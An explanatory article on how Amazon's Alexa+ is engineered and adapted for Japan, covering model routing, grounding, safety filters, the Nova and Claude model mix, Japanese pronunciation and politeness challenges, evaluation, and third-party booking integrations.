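The main risk is that in the 15 cases out of 100 where the fast model is wrong, the system has begun to do something the customer didn't ask for. That is acceptable if it has only looked up a list of songs, but not if it has sent a message to the customer's boss. Tran therefore said that the technique is only suitable for API calls that are harmless if wrong, or that the system can undo.

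He also mentioned "idempotent" calls, which have the same effect whether they are made once or twice. "Set the air conditioner to 26 degrees" is idempotent, but "Make it two degrees cooler" is not. Neither is putting a rain jacket in a shopping cart, since a repeated call could leave two jackets there. Idempotence protects against duplicate calls, but an idempotent call can still be the wrong one, such as switching on the bedroom light at night and waking someone who is asleep there.

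Many requests have a harmless part and a risky part. For a restaurant booking, software can search for available tables as soon as the fast model's output calls for it, but wait to reserve one until the slow model's output agrees. Tran did not say whether Amazon divides requests this way, but his rule would allow it.

The technique also uses more computing power, because two models run for every request. Tran described a more extreme version, in which the system would run every available model and use whichever answer was fastest or best. He said this could save time but would use a lot of computing power.

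### Reliable lamps and lively conversation

A language model usually picks among the likely next tokens with some randomness, so the same request can produce different replies. This variation is welcome in conversation but is a defect when a user asks for a light to be switched on. Tran said that playing the right music on the right speaker "most of the time" was not acceptable.

As Amazon's engineers made the system faster and more consistent, its conversation became more robotic, so they had to undo some of their work and allow more variation again. "Turn on the lights" should have the same result every time, but the response to "I'm bored" can vary. Alexa+ might offer music one time and suggest returning to an earlier chat about travel the next.

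People wrote the original Alexa's jokes in advance. Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice-president in charge of Alexa and Echo, recalled a team of comedy writers in *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era*, an interview with the Association for Advancing Automation. Alexa also had prepared answers to marriage proposals, which more than a million people had made by 2017. With Alexa+, Amazon can't write the replies itself and can only make good ones more likely through how it trains the models. Rausch called this a very different approach.

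Rausch also offered some evidence that the livelier assistant is worthwhile. Customers who moved from the original Alexa to Alexa+ listened to 25% more music, which surprised Amazon. He attributed the increase to conversations about artists and to requests the old software couldn't handle, such as playing songs in the order a band wrote them. The figure compares the same customers before and after the switch, which is better than comparing two different groups. But people tend to experiment with new products, and Rausch didn't say how long the increase lasted.

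In 2026, cost became another reason to make replies more predictable. TechNews 科技新報's *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026) cites internal documents, obtained by Business Insider, that show Amazon saving computing power by reusing earlier work and giving more "deterministic" replies. The documents date from late 2025 and early 2026, around the time of Tran's talk. This approach benefits both customers and Amazon when the request involves a lamp or timer, but using it widely in conversation could bring back some of the robotic tone that Tran's team had tried to remove.

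### Checking answers against sources

A model's training doesn't cover later events, so on its own the model may give an outdated answer or make one up. The usual remedy is grounding, in which software retrieves relevant material from a source outside the model, adds it to the prompt, and has the model base its answer on that material. The most common form is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If a customer asks who won last night's baseball game, the system can look up the result and use the model only to word the answer.

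For news, Amazon made agreements with the Associated Press, Reuters, The Washington Post and more than 200 other outlets before the American launch. These sources give the model current information to work from, but it can still misread an article or combine two stories incorrectly.

The model also needs accurate information about the household. Tran described a model that invents 67 speakers in a home that has five. It might then "play" a song on a speaker that doesn't exist and report success. To prevent this, the system includes the real list of devices in the prompt for a music request. It also includes parts of earlier conversation. In Tokyo, Maruyama asked Alexa+ to put "the second" piece of rainwear in her cart, a request that made sense only with the preceding search results.

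Amazon also wants its assistant to show some character rather than just recite sources. Tran's example was a baseball answer that teases the New York Yankees because the customer supports the Boston Red Sox. The model can make up the teasing, but the score has to come from a source. It is difficult to let a model improvise around a fact without altering it.

### Safety filters

Alexa+ talks to families, including children, so Amazon also has to prevent harmful replies. The prompt instructs the model to behave safely, but Tran's team did not rely on that instruction alone. They added separate filters, or guardrails, that check the model's input and output.

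Checking both the request and the answer makes sense because each filter can miss things that the other catches. An input filter can stop a request for something dangerous before it reaches the model, but it can't stop a harmful answer to an innocent question, because that answer doesn't exist yet. An output filter can catch the answer, but it has to check it before the speaker plays it, which presumably adds a little more delay.

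The models themselves provide some protection. *Claude and Alexa+*, an announcement by Anthropic, the AI company whose Claude models Amazon uses, mentions resistance to "jailbreaking", or wording a request so that a model ignores its safety rules. Tran gave no figures for how often the filters fail or block something harmless.

### Which models do the work

Alexa+ has always run on more than one model. At the American launch in 2025, Amazon named its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. Alexa+ reaches both through Bedrock, an AWS service that gives developers access to models from several companies. Because every model connects the same way, Amazon's engineers can switch models while the assistant is running. Amazon also adjusted each model to fit Alexa's personality, because customers might otherwise notice its character change mid-conversation.

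Many requests need no language model at all. Tran said that using one for "Alexa, stop" would be overkill. He gave a less obvious example too. Customers can email Alexa+ a school schedule as a PDF and later ask when homework is due. A language model could answer, but only if the system put the whole document into the prompt, and it would first have to work out whether the question was about the document. Tran said that a smaller model, which his team had built for this one purpose, could do the job just as well. (Kazuya's two transcripts disagree on this sentence, and in the earlier one he appears to say the opposite. The later version fits the rest of his argument.)

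By June 2026, Alexa used "over 70 models", according to Rausch's interview. He said that Amazon trains them differently and uses them for different parts of the system. Many of them are probably small models like the one for school schedules, rather than chatbots.

#### Nova or Claude?

The share of the work each model family does has been in dispute since the launch. In February 2025, CNBC reported that Claude was handling most of the questions people asked the new Alexa. Amazon called the report false. A spokesperson said Nova had handled over 70% of conversations in the previous four weeks, "including complex requests", according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Denies Anthropic AI Is Powering Advanced Alexa Capabilities*. NBC Miami reported that the spokesperson also said the difference did not matter to customers and that Alexa+ always used "the best model for each task".

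Amazon's figure covered a period before American customers had access to Alexa+, so it must have come from tests. About a year later, according to Parameter, the company gave the same figure for the service in use, with Nova models handling over 70% of Alexa interactions.

Even if this is accurate, Alexa+ could still depend heavily on Claude, because a request for a timer and a request to plan a holiday count equally in a share of interactions. As an invented example, if Claude handled 30% of interactions and each cost ten times as much as one handled by Nova, Claude would account for about 81% of the cost of running the models. Amazon could therefore worry about its bill for Claude even if Nova handled most interactions.

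Perloff's *Amazon Could Pay More for Anthropic Technology Under New Deal* reports that Anthropic renegotiated part of its agreement with Amazon in 2026, which made its models more expensive to use in Amazon's products. Amazon, evidently worried about the cost, responded by looking at alternatives, including models from OpenAI and its own Nova family. The new prices take effect in 2027 and depend on the number of tokens, according to The Next Web's *Amazon seeks cheaper AI alternatives as Anthropic shifts to token-based pricing* (2026), which also reported that Alexa was among the products that relied heavily on Claude. With token-based prices, shortening prompts saves money as well as time.

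Documents described by TechNews 科技新報 show that Amazon had begun to move requests from Claude to its own models by early 2026. In July, Amazon decided to wind down most of its main Nova models and concentrate on one new model, according to *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026). Those being wound down included Nova Premier, Nova Omni, the video generator Reel and the image generator Canvas. It isn't clear whether Alexa+ used any of them.

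At re:Invent in December 2026, Amazon presented Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) reported that Amazon built Ergo for software engineering and for long tasks with many steps. There is no sign so far that Alexa+ uses it. A model of that size seems an unlikely choice for simple requests such as switching on a lamp, although it might suit longer tasks.

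Android Authority's *Amazon's next Alexa upgrade could handle complex tasks* (2026) reported that Amazon was working on a project called Moonraker, which would let Alexa carry out several connected tasks after a single request and could need more than $100 million worth of AI chips in 2026. The article presents this as something Alexa+ can't do, though Amazon had said at the American launch that Alexa+ could book a lunch and tell a friend about it. Moonraker is presumably meant for longer chains of tasks, where small errors would add up even faster.

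#### The models behind the Japanese version

Amazon does not appear to have disclosed which models serve customers in Japan. Japanese coverage of the launch, such as ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026), describes Alexa+ only as an assistant with generative AI. Nova and Claude are the most likely candidates, since both were part of the system from the start. Amazon may use them in different proportions for Japanese than for English, because a model that routes English requests quickly and accurately may not do as well in another language. Amazon could also change the selection without customers noticing, since it can replace a model without updating Echo devices.

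## How Alexa+ was adapted to Japanese

Amazon claims that Alexa+ converses "as if it grew up in Japan". To do so, it has to recognize Japanese speech, understand what the speaker means and pronounce its reply correctly. Each step has its own difficulties in Japanese, and mistakes can make the assistant sound foreign or do the wrong thing.

### Words that sound alike

*Kōen* can mean a park (公園), a lecture (講演) or a stage performance (公演), and all three sound the same in standard Japanese. This is mainly a problem for speech recognition, because the software has to choose characters for the sounds. If someone says "Doyōbi no kōen o yotei ni irete" ("Put Saturday's *kōen* in my calendar") and means a lecture, the software could enter the word for "park" instead.

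Context often helps identify the intended word. A person who wants tickets for a *kōen* probably means a performance, and a large language model may infer this from "tickets" even if the speech recognition software chose the characters for "park". But a short command such as "Kōen o shirabete" ("Look up *kōen*") lacks that context, so Alexa+ would have to guess or ask.

### Characters with several readings

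Speaking the reply involves the opposite problem, since the same characters can have several pronunciations. 一日 is *ichinichi* when it means "one day" and *tsuitachi* when it means the first of the month. Japanese listeners would easily notice the mistake if an assistant announced an appointment on 1 November as "jūichigatsu ichinichi" instead of "jūichigatsu tsuitachi". A wrong pronunciation can also change the meaning. 行った means "went" when pronounced *itta* and "carried out" when pronounced *okonatta*.

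*Optimizing Japanese text-to-speech with Amazon Polly*, an AWS article by Kayoko Yanagisawa, includes both *itta* and *okonatta* as examples. Yanagisawa had worked on Japanese voices for Alexa and for Polly, Amazon's text-to-speech service. Names are especially hard, and she counts at least 28 readings for the first name 愛, including Ai, Megumi and Mana. Japanese also has no spaces between words, so software can divide 東京都 into "Tokyo" and "metropolis" or into "east" and "Kyoto". Yanagisawa was describing an older system, but a newer one has to read the same characters.

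*Sarashina2.2-TTS* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often current speech systems choose the right reading of a kanji. Its test has 13,095 sentences, checked by 35 native speakers, and covers the 4,378 readings of the 2,136 characters on Japan's official list for regular use. Each system spoke three sentences per reading, five times each. The middle column below gives the share of readings that a system got right all 15 times.

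| Speech system | Readings always right | Extra errors when imitating a non-Japanese voice sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sarashina2.2-TTS | 81.5% | None |
| T5Gemma-TTS | 79.7% | 18% |
| FireRedTTS-2 | 66.3% | 168% |
| FishAudio S1-mini | 63.6% | 113% |
| Qwen3-TTS | 58.3% | 328% |

The systems almost never mispronounced the first character of 出発 (*shuppatsu*, "departure"). The same character has a rare reading in 出納 (*suitō*, "receipts and payments"), and four of the five systems mispronounced it there at least 14 times out of 15.

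Amazon's system was not among the five tested, and SB Intuitions developed both the test and the winning system. The test also gives rare readings as much weight as everyday ones, so it overstates how often the systems would mispronounce words at home. On a set of 5,000 more ordinary sentences, Liu and colleagues found that the two best systems got about 3% of the sounds wrong and the worst about 16%. For Alexa+, errors are most likely in the names of people, places and restaurants, which are common in calendars and bookings.

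### Pitch accent

In Tokyo, *hashi* means "chopsticks" if the pitch starts high and falls, and "bridge" if it starts low and rises. This difference is called pitch accent, and ordinary Japanese writing doesn't show it. Pitch accent can help software recognize a word, but it matters most when Alexa+ speaks. A wrong pitch usually just sounds odd because the context makes the meaning clear, but sometimes it changes the meaning of the whole sentence. For example, 毎日新聞を読む means either "I read the newspaper every day" or "I read the Mainichi newspaper", depending on the pitch.

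An accent dictionary solves only part of the problem, because a word's accent can change in a compound. In *onsei* ("speech"), the pitch falls after the first beat, and in *gōsei* ("synthesis") it doesn't fall at all. In the compound *onsei gōsei* ("speech synthesis"), the fall moves to the beginning of the second word. In *Mora-Level Prosody Prediction for Text-to-Speech Using Japanese BERT Without Accentual Labels*, Ogura, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) point out that systems with accent dictionaries sometimes mispronounce such compounds, as well as words the dictionaries lack.

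Training data is scarce too. According to *Building Tailored Speech Recognizers for Japanese Speaking Assessment* (2025), the largest multi-speaker collection of speech with hand-marked pitch accents has only 45 hours. Companies can have larger collections of their own. LY Corporation, which runs Yahoo! Japan and the messaging service Line, trained a speech system on about 208 hours.

Its researchers used that system to show that common automatic tests of speech quality miss wrong accents. In *PASQA* (Kawamura, Shirahata and colleagues, 2026), they made three versions of each sentence: one with correct accents, one with a few wrong accents and one with mostly wrong accents. Fifteen native speakers rated 120 recordings, and their average ratings put the three versions in the right order 92.5% of the time. Six widely used automatic scores did so between 7.5% and 17.5% of the time. Random guessing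 would be right about 17% of the time, since three recordings can go in six orders.

The researchers then trained their own scoring model on deliberately wrong accents, and it ordered 85% of the sets correctly. With speech from an OpenAI system, it chose the version with better accents in 78% of pairs, compared with 98% for native listeners. If Amazon relied on the usual automatic scores, it could improve them without noticing accent errors, such as Alexa+ pronouncing "chopsticks" as "bridge". To catch these errors, it needs Japanese listeners or a test designed for pitch accent.

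### Missing subjects and objects

Japanese speakers leave out what they think the listener already knows. After a conversation about Kaoru and Tsubasa, someone might just say "Denwa shite" ("Call"), where an English speaker would normally have to add "him", "her" or "them". Alexa+ may recognize every word correctly and still be unable to identify whom to call. In similar requests, a wrong guess could send a message or a photo to the wrong person.

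Verbs sometimes supply the missing information. "Kaoru ga hon o kureta" means that Kaoru gave a book to the speaker or someone close to the speaker, such as a family member. If the verb is *ageta* instead of *kureta*, Kaoru gave the book to someone else. To use this clue, a model needs information about who is close to the speaker.

An assistant can also make grammatical mistakes in its reply. A Japanese speaker can say *samui* ("I'm cold") about herself, but to say that her mother is cold she would normally use *samugatte iru*, roughly "is showing signs of being cold", because she can't feel her mother's sensations directly. *Inconsistent Tokenizations Cause Language Models to be Perplexed by Japanese Grammar* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, broke this kind of rule. In the same study, models with 7 to 10 billion parameters sometimes used unusual, roundabout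 phrases. Newer models may do better, but according to the paper, common Japanese benchmarks mostly test general abilities and don't check this kind of grammar.

### Keigo and the word for "you"

Keigo, the system of polite and honorific speech, has three main parts: respectful verbs for what the other person does, humble verbs for what the speaker does, and generally polite endings. The verb "to eat" is *taberu* in its plain form, *tabemasu* in its polite form, *meshiagaru* in its respectful form and *itadaku* in its humble form. If Alexa+ asked a user "Nani o itadakimasu ka" ("What would you like to eat?"), it would wrongly use the humble verb for the user's action. "Nani o meshiagarimasu ka" would be correct, though at home it might sound as formal as a waiter.

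Keigo mainly affects the spoken reply, but it can also help Alexa+ understand requests. In "Nanji ni irasshaimasu ka" ("What time is … coming?"), the respectful verb shows that the unstated subject is not the speaker.

Choosing a word for "you" raises a similar problem. *Anata* is fairly polite but can sound distant, *kimi* is familiar, and *omae* is rough or intimate. Japanese speakers often avoid all three by using the other person's name. Alexa+ did the same at the Tokyo event when it told a nervous Maruyama "Mai-san nara daijōbu desu yo" ("You'll be fine, Mai"). It used *anata* only when introducing itself, in an advertisement-like promise to make "your" daily life more convenient.

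Amazon says that Alexa+ recognizes the difference between casual and formal speech but is still "learning when and how to use keigo".

Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, tested a Japanese model with 1.5 billion parameters on this kind of judgment. He wrote pairs of situations that differed in one detail, such as how much respect the listener was owed, and gave the model two possible continuations. He then checked whether the continuation the model rated as more likely changed with the situation. It did for 93% of the 56 items on keigo, 77% of the items on omitted subjects and 79% of the items on verbs such as *kureru* and *ageru*.

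These results suggest that even a small model can recognize formality, and that working out who did what is harder. They don't show much about how polite Alexa+ is in practice, because choosing between two prepared endings is much easier than keeping the right tone through a long conversation with several family members. Independent native speakers also have yet to check Braun's items.

### When "daijōbu" means no

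Amazon cites *daijōbu*, which literally means something like "all right", as an example of a word whose meaning depends on context. If Alexa+ offers to turn on the heater and the user answers "Daijōbu", she probably means "No, thank you". If it asks whether it's all right to order more rice, the same answer means "Yes".

Speech recognition doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the user's words are clearly audible in both cases. Alexa+ has to interpret the answer using the wording of its own question, and perhaps the user's tone of voice. If it mistakes a refusal for consent, it could buy something the user didn't want.

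At the event, Alexa+ explained that *daijōbu* could mean either "OK" or "no, thank you". That doesn't show that it can tell which meaning a customer intends during a purchase. In the restaurant demonstration, Maruyama accepted the booking with "Onegai" ("Please"), which can hardly mean no. A cautious assistant would ask again after a bare "Daijōbu" whenever money was involved.

Braun also tried to test indirect refusals, such as "Chotto…" ("It's a little…"), which politely turns down an invitation. The more likely continuation changed in only 43% of items, but he attributes this to his test, in which polite refusals also tended to differ in length from blunt ones.

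### Regional dialects

Dialects add to these difficulties. *Naosu* means "to repair" in standard Japanese, but people in much of western Japan also use it to mean "to put away". If a user in Osaka asks where to *naosu* the winter bedding, they want to know where to store it, but an assistant that knows only standard Japanese might suggest a repair shop.

*Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 20 dialects. The models translated sentences into English, once from standard Japanese and once from dialect. The study divided the dialect score by the standard Japanese score, so a ratio of 1 would mean that dialect made no difference. The ratios ranged from 0.73 to 0.86 for written sentences and from 0.64 to 0.78 for speech.

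The models had particular trouble with the northern dialects of Tsugaru and Akita, which use many words that are rare in standard Japanese. Training on other dialect recordings generally helped, and so did further training of the part of the system that processes sound.

The speech comparison is imperfect because people recorded the dialect sentences, while a computer voice read the standard ones. The models were also fairly small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Alexa+ probably uses stronger ones, and understanding a command like "turn on the light" is easier than translating a sentence. Even so, Alexa+ will probably misunderstand dialect speakers more often than speakers of standard Japanese, unless Amazon has trained it on a lot of dialect.

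### The techniques Amazon names

Amazon says that reinforcement learning, accent-neutral speech representations and regional embeddings help Alexa+ understand "global customers". It does not explain these techniques, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the Japanese version. Amazon's work in other countries and its published research give some idea of what the techniques do.

#### Reinforcement learning

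In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, people or software score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For Japanese, Amazon could give a low score when Alexa+ uses a humble verb for the customer's actions, or when it places an order after the customer says "Daijōbu" to mean no.

Mexico was the first country to get Alexa+ in a language other than English. In Amazon's article about that launch, Megan Ganji, head of applied science for Alexa International, explained that models learn mostly from English because it is so common on the internet. If a Spanish speaker asked for a Bruce Springsteen song with an English title, Alexa+ might reply in English because most of the request was in English. Her team used reinforcement learning and more training data in Spanish, Italian and other languages to correct such behaviour. The same problem could easily arise in Japan,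 where the request "Dancing in the Dark o kakete" ("Play Dancing in the Dark") has only two Japanese words.

The Mexican version at first sounded unnaturally stiff, so engineers made it friendlier and less formal. Amazon shares its underlying models between countries, and Ganji said that making Alexa+ warmer for Mexico should not change the formality that people expect elsewhere. Such a change could do harm in Japan, for example.

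Another risk is that Alexa+ makes too many local references. An early Canadian version mentioned moose too often. If Amazon rewarded Japanese replies simply for sounding Japanese, Alexa+ might mention cherry blossom in answers to unrelated questions, such as ones about traffic. Amazon hasn't published what it rewarded in Japanese.

#### Accent-neutral speech representations

A speech representation is a set of numbers that a model computes from a recording and uses in later steps. In an accent-neutral representation, the numbers should be nearly the same whether a person from Tokyo or Osaka says a sentence, so that the system can recognize the words regardless of accent.

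Ordinary speech representations are not neutral to regional accent, so engineers who want neutral ones have to train for it. *Do Speech Representations Preserve Regional Accent Across Read and Spontaneous Speech?* (2026) found that a simple classifier using representations from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, could place speakers in the correct one of nine regions about 49% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

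Amazon's research suggests that removing all regional information can reduce accuracy. Amazon Science's *Adapting Alexa to regional language variations* describes an older system that sorted English requests by topic. When researchers forced its shared part to ignore whether a request was American, British, Indian or Canadian, accuracy generally fell, with a slight gain only for British English. That system worked on the content of requests, so the result may not apply directly to how they sound.

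Another Amazon project, *Don't stop self-supervision*, took the opposite approach and added a small component for each of four accents. This reduced speech recognition errors by an average of 22.7%.

Japanese pitch accent makes full neutrality especially difficult. In Osaka the pitch of *hashi* is roughly the reverse of Tokyo's, so a pattern that means "chopsticks" in one city means "bridge" in the other. A system that uses pitch but ignores the speaker's region could confuse the two words, and ignoring pitch as well would remove a useful clue.

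Amazon may also have meant the assistant's own voice. Amazon Science's *Improving quality and robustness in LLM-based text-to-speech systems* describes "accent leakage", in which a voice recorded in English keeps its English accent when the system uses it to speak French. Amazon reduces this by training further on speech from the target country. Liu and colleagues' results with non-Japanese voice samples show that a similar problem can make Japanese pronunciation much worse.

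The same Amazon system predicts the sounds of a sentence before speaking it, which helps with English words such as "read" and should in principle help with 一日. Amazon reported quality gains of 5% to 20%, but it tested only nine varieties of European languages, not Japanese.

#### Regional embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something, such as a word, a person or a place. Training adjusts the numbers so that similar things have similar lists. A regional embedding would represent where a speaker comes from or where a conversation is taking place, so the model could interpret the same words differently in different regions.

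The characters 日本橋, for example, name a district pronounced Nihonbashi in Tokyo and another pronounced Nipponbashi in Osaka. With a regional embedding for Osaka, Alexa+ could favour the local pronunciation when giving directions, and "put away" as the meaning of *naosu*. These uses are guesses, because Amazon hasn't said whether its "regions" are parts of Japan or whole countries.

The older topic-sorting system similarly combined a shared model of English with a separate model for each country, and learned how much weight to give each. This improved accuracy by 18% to 116% over models trained on one country's English alone. Amazon has also transferred knowledge between languages. Amazon Science's *Training a machine learning model in English improves its performance in Japanese* reports that a model for finding names in sentences improved by 5.9% and 7.4% on two Japanese datasets when researchers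 started from an English model and wrote the Japanese words in Roman letters.

### The team and testers in Japan

At the Tokyo event, Visconti said that a dedicated team in Japan worked on Alexa+ every day and refined it with customers in a beta programme. He said the level of formality was among the hardest things to get right, because Japanese ranges from casual talk between friends to conversations with superiors at work. The team wanted a style that was neither too casual nor too stiff.

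In the demonstration, Alexa+ mostly used the polite endings *desu* and *masu*, adding *yo* and *ne* to sound friendlier. It ended its introduction with the casual "Yoroshiku ne" (roughly "Nice to meet you"). When asked to choose between the Osaka and Hiroshima styles of okonomiyaki, a savoury pancake, it praised both and then said "Watashi wa Hiroshima-ha kana" ("I suppose I'm on Hiroshima's side"). Maruyama, who is from Hiroshima, was pleased. A stage demonstration is an easy test, though, and nobody there spoke to Alexa+ as a tired teenager or a formal older man would.

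Amazon has not said how long the beta programme lasted, how many people took part or which parts of Japan they came from. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* reports that one tester in Amazon's video noticed an odd intonation that had improved the next time she asked. Amazon may have corrected the pronunciation, or the system may simply have spoken the word differently the second time.

Alexa+ also has a new voice. For the Mexican version, Amazon looked for voice actors with a suitable local accent and recorded them in conversation, then trained its models on the recordings. It probably did something similar in Japan.

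### How Amazon evaluates its Japanese

Two job advertisements contain more information about quality control than the launch announcement does. Amazon's *Sr. Product Manager* (2026), posted on 25 May, five months before the launch, is for a role in Tokyo in charge of Alexa's Japanese. Amazon's *Sr. NLP Engineer* describes nearly the same job and requires a native speaker of Japanese.

The person's duties include designing sets of test sentences, some of them for pitch accent, and deciding which faults are "showstoppers". The advertisements list the main pitfalls of Japanese as words that sound or look alike, pitch accent, omitted subjects and objects, and keigo.

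They also mention regression testing, which means rerunning the same tests after every change to check that nothing else has broken. If engineers made Alexa+ friendlier, for instance, a regression test could reveal that it had started to address grandparents too casually. On a typical day, the new employee would compare candidate models on general performance and on Japanese features such as pitch accent, then explain to American engineers why Japanese causes errors that never appear in English. This suggests that results in Japanese can influence which models Amazon uses in Japan.

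The preferred qualifications in the engineer's job advertisement include experience with human annotation, in which people label or correct examples, and with "LLM-as-a-judge", in which one language model grades another's answers. A model can grade thousands of replies cheaply and faster than people can, but it may miss mistakes in Japanese that it would make itself. Human annotators may disagree about whether a sentence is friendly or too familiar.

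A job advertisement describes what a company wants done, so Amazon may not have had all of this in place by October. It has published no results for Alexa+ on pitch accent, keigo or dialects, so customers can't check what standard it required before launch.

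## What it can do with Japanese services and home appliances

When early access began on 29 October 2026, customers in Japan could use Alexa+ to control appliances, play music, manage a calendar and add Amazon products to a shopping cart. They couldn't yet use it to book a restaurant, have a meal delivered or buy a concert ticket.

### Which services worked at launch

Amazon listed four outside services as planned: Tabelog for restaurant bookings, Uber Eats and Demae-can (出前館) for deliveries, and Ticket Pia (チケットぴあ) for tickets. The table also includes the other services and brands that Amazon or 日本時事新聞 mentioned at the time.

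| Service | Use | Status on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tabelog | Restaurant bookings | Planned, no date |
| Uber Eats | Meals, groceries and household goods | Planned, no date |
| Demae-can | Meals | Planned, no date |
| Ticket Pia | Tickets | Planned, no date |
| Delish Kitchen | Recipes | Unclear |
| Kyodo News | News | Probably available |
| Amazon Music, Spotify, Prime Video | Music and video | Available, some content needs a subscription |
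| SwitchBot, Panasonic and others | Home appliances | Available with compatible products |

Delish Kitchen (デリッシュキッチン) is a Japanese cooking video service. It is unclear whether Alexa+ already supports it. 日本時事新聞 reports that a user can tell Alexa+ what is in the fridge and get a Delish Kitchen recipe, and does not list this among the planned features. But at the Tokyo event, Gianmaria Visconti named Delish Kitchen, along with Tabelog and Uber Eats, as partners that Alexa+ would support one after another. Alexa+ suggested a recipe for chicken, spinach and eggs in a demonstration in the event's kitchen, but this doesn't settle the question, because a language model can do that without a recipe service.

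Amazon wrote that customers in Japan "will stay informed" with news from Kyodo News, one of the country's main news agencies, and did not include it with the planned services. News also takes less preparation because it requires no booking, payment or linked account.

None of the four planned services appears to have started by early December. Uber Eats may be easier to add, because Amazon already offers ordering through it outside Japan. Amazon has no earlier version to adapt for Tabelog, Demae-can or Ticket Pia, which operate mainly in Japan.

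The wait could be long, judging by Germany, where Alexa+ arrived on 7 May 2026. At the end of October, nearly six months later, Amazon's website still listed the cinema ticket service Kinoheld and the email services GMX and Web.de as coming "during the year". Amazon may not have updated that sentence, but it seems to launch the assistant first and add local partners later.

Alexa+ could already handle music and video requests. CoRRiENTE saw it respond to requests for a suspense drama with the actor Hidetoshi Nishijima and for the theme song of the anime *The Apothecary Diaries*. Alexa+ could also find a song from half-remembered lyrics.

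### A restaurant booking, step by step

Mai Maruyama's restaurant booking on stage is the clearest example of what Amazon has promised. She gave Alexa+ the date, the time and the number of guests, but it had to determine the restaurant from information it already had about her.

Alexa+ checked availability, named a restaurant with a free table, repeated the details and asked Maruyama whether to book. After she agreed, it said that it had made the reservation and put it in her calendar.

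In a second demonstration, someone wanted to show a nephew a rocket in Tokyo, and Alexa+ suggested the National Museum of Nature and Science in Ueno. Later in the same conversation, Alexa+ booked a grilled-meat restaurant in Ueno and added the meal to the calendar.

To use a real booking service, the customer would first have to open the Alexa app, choose the service from a list and link it, according to Amazon's *Connect Your Third-Party Services to Alexa+*. Amazon's *About Dining Reservations with Alexa+* describes the conversation that follows in countries where bookings already work. Alexa+ may ask what kind of food the customer wants and where. If the restaurant is full, Alexa+ suggests others, and if the restaurant doesn't take bookings through Alexa, it may give the customer the restaurant's contact details.

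Before making a booking, Alexa+ asks the customer for permission to share some of their profile with the booking service. Maruyama did not have to answer that question on stage. After the booking, the service emails a confirmation, and the customer can later ask Alexa+ to change the number of guests, move the booking or cancel it. The service's terms apply and may include cancellation fees.

Amazon has not published a Japanese version of these steps for Tabelog, so some details could differ.

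### Where a mistake would cost money

If Alexa+ booked the wrong evening at a restaurant that charges no-shows the full price, a party of four with a set menu at 8,000 yen each would be charged 32,000 yen. The calendar entry might not help the user catch the mistake, since Alexa+ would copy the wrong date into it.

Customers have the best chance of catching an error when Alexa+ repeats the details before booking. In the demonstration, it repeated everything except the location. That is fine for a restaurant with one branch, but a customer who wants a chain's Shibuya branch could easily confirm a booking at the Shinjuku one.

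Mistakes with food deliveries are usually cheaper but harder to undo, because a restaurant can't resell a meal it has already cooked. A wrong ticket could be the most expensive mistake, since sellers in Japan often don't give refunds when a buyer chooses the wrong day. Ordinary Amazon purchases carry less risk because customers can return many products, and an item in the cart costs nothing until they order it.

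Amazon promises that Alexa+ will check with the customer before it places an order. 日本時事新聞 argued that customers' trust will depend on how consistently it does so, because people have fewer chances to notice an error as Alexa+ does more for them. The newspaper also couldn't tell from the announcement whether parents can read an email to their child's school before Alexa+ sends it, and a sent email can't be taken back.

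A proposal for the Japanese government's guidelines on generative AI in its own offices would have a staff member confirm actions that can't be reversed, such as money transfers. By that standard, Alexa+ should ask the user to confirm before it sends an email as well as before it spends money.

A customer could also say "yes" to "Shall I book?" without knowing about a cancellation fee. Amazon has not said whether Alexa+ in Japan will read out such fees, or the total price of a delivery including the service charge.

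### How companies connect to Alexa+

When Amazon unveiled Alexa+ in February 2025, it offered companies two main ways to let the assistant carry out tasks for their customers. Yoshitake (2025) described both in *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+*. An SDK (software development kit) is a set of tools for programmers.

The first way was through an API. A ticket seller that already had one for searching events and buying seats could connect it to Alexa+ with Amazon's kit, and the language model would call it when needed. In Yoshitake's example, Alexa+ tells a customer that tickets for a favourite artist have dropped to an acceptable price, and the customer can then buy them through Ticketmaster with a payment method saved at Amazon.

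The second way, for companies without a suitable API, was for Alexa+ to operate the company's website much as a person does, but within the tasks and steps that the company had defined using Amazon's kit. A customer could ask for a well-reviewed plumber who was free at the weekend, and Alexa+ would go through the site, arrange the visit and pay if necessary. Marco Zappacosta, the head of Thumbtack, an American company that finds people for such jobs, said this method helped the company launch sooner.

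By 2026, Amazon no longer listed the second way on *Build for Alexa+*, its page for companies that want to join. Amazon may have dropped it or may offer it only privately. There is no sign that it is available in Japan.

The current options are:

- the Category SDK, for restaurant reservations, food ordering, ticketing, ride booking, home services and local bookings
- the MCP Toolkit, for other kinds of service
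- the Smart Home AI Toolkit, for makers of appliances

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside services. A company sets up a "server" that describes what its service can do, and any assistant that supports the standard can use it, so an airline that has already built one for a chatbot could reuse much of the work for Alexa+. Amazon's *Choose the Proper Alexa+ Integration Approach* requires these servers to answer within half a second, which would leave time for the language model and the spoken reply without a long silence. Companies in the six main categories can also use MCP, but Amazon recommends ordinary APIs to those that already have good ones and need fast responses.

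Amazon does not list the countries where each option is available. The four services planned for Japan are most likely using the Category SDK, since they all fit its categories. One takes restaurant reservations, two deliver food and one sells tickets. Amazon claims a company can build a finished service with this kit in weeks. If that is right, programming alone probably doesn't explain why Tabelog has no launch date. Testing in Japanese or business negotiations may be taking longer.

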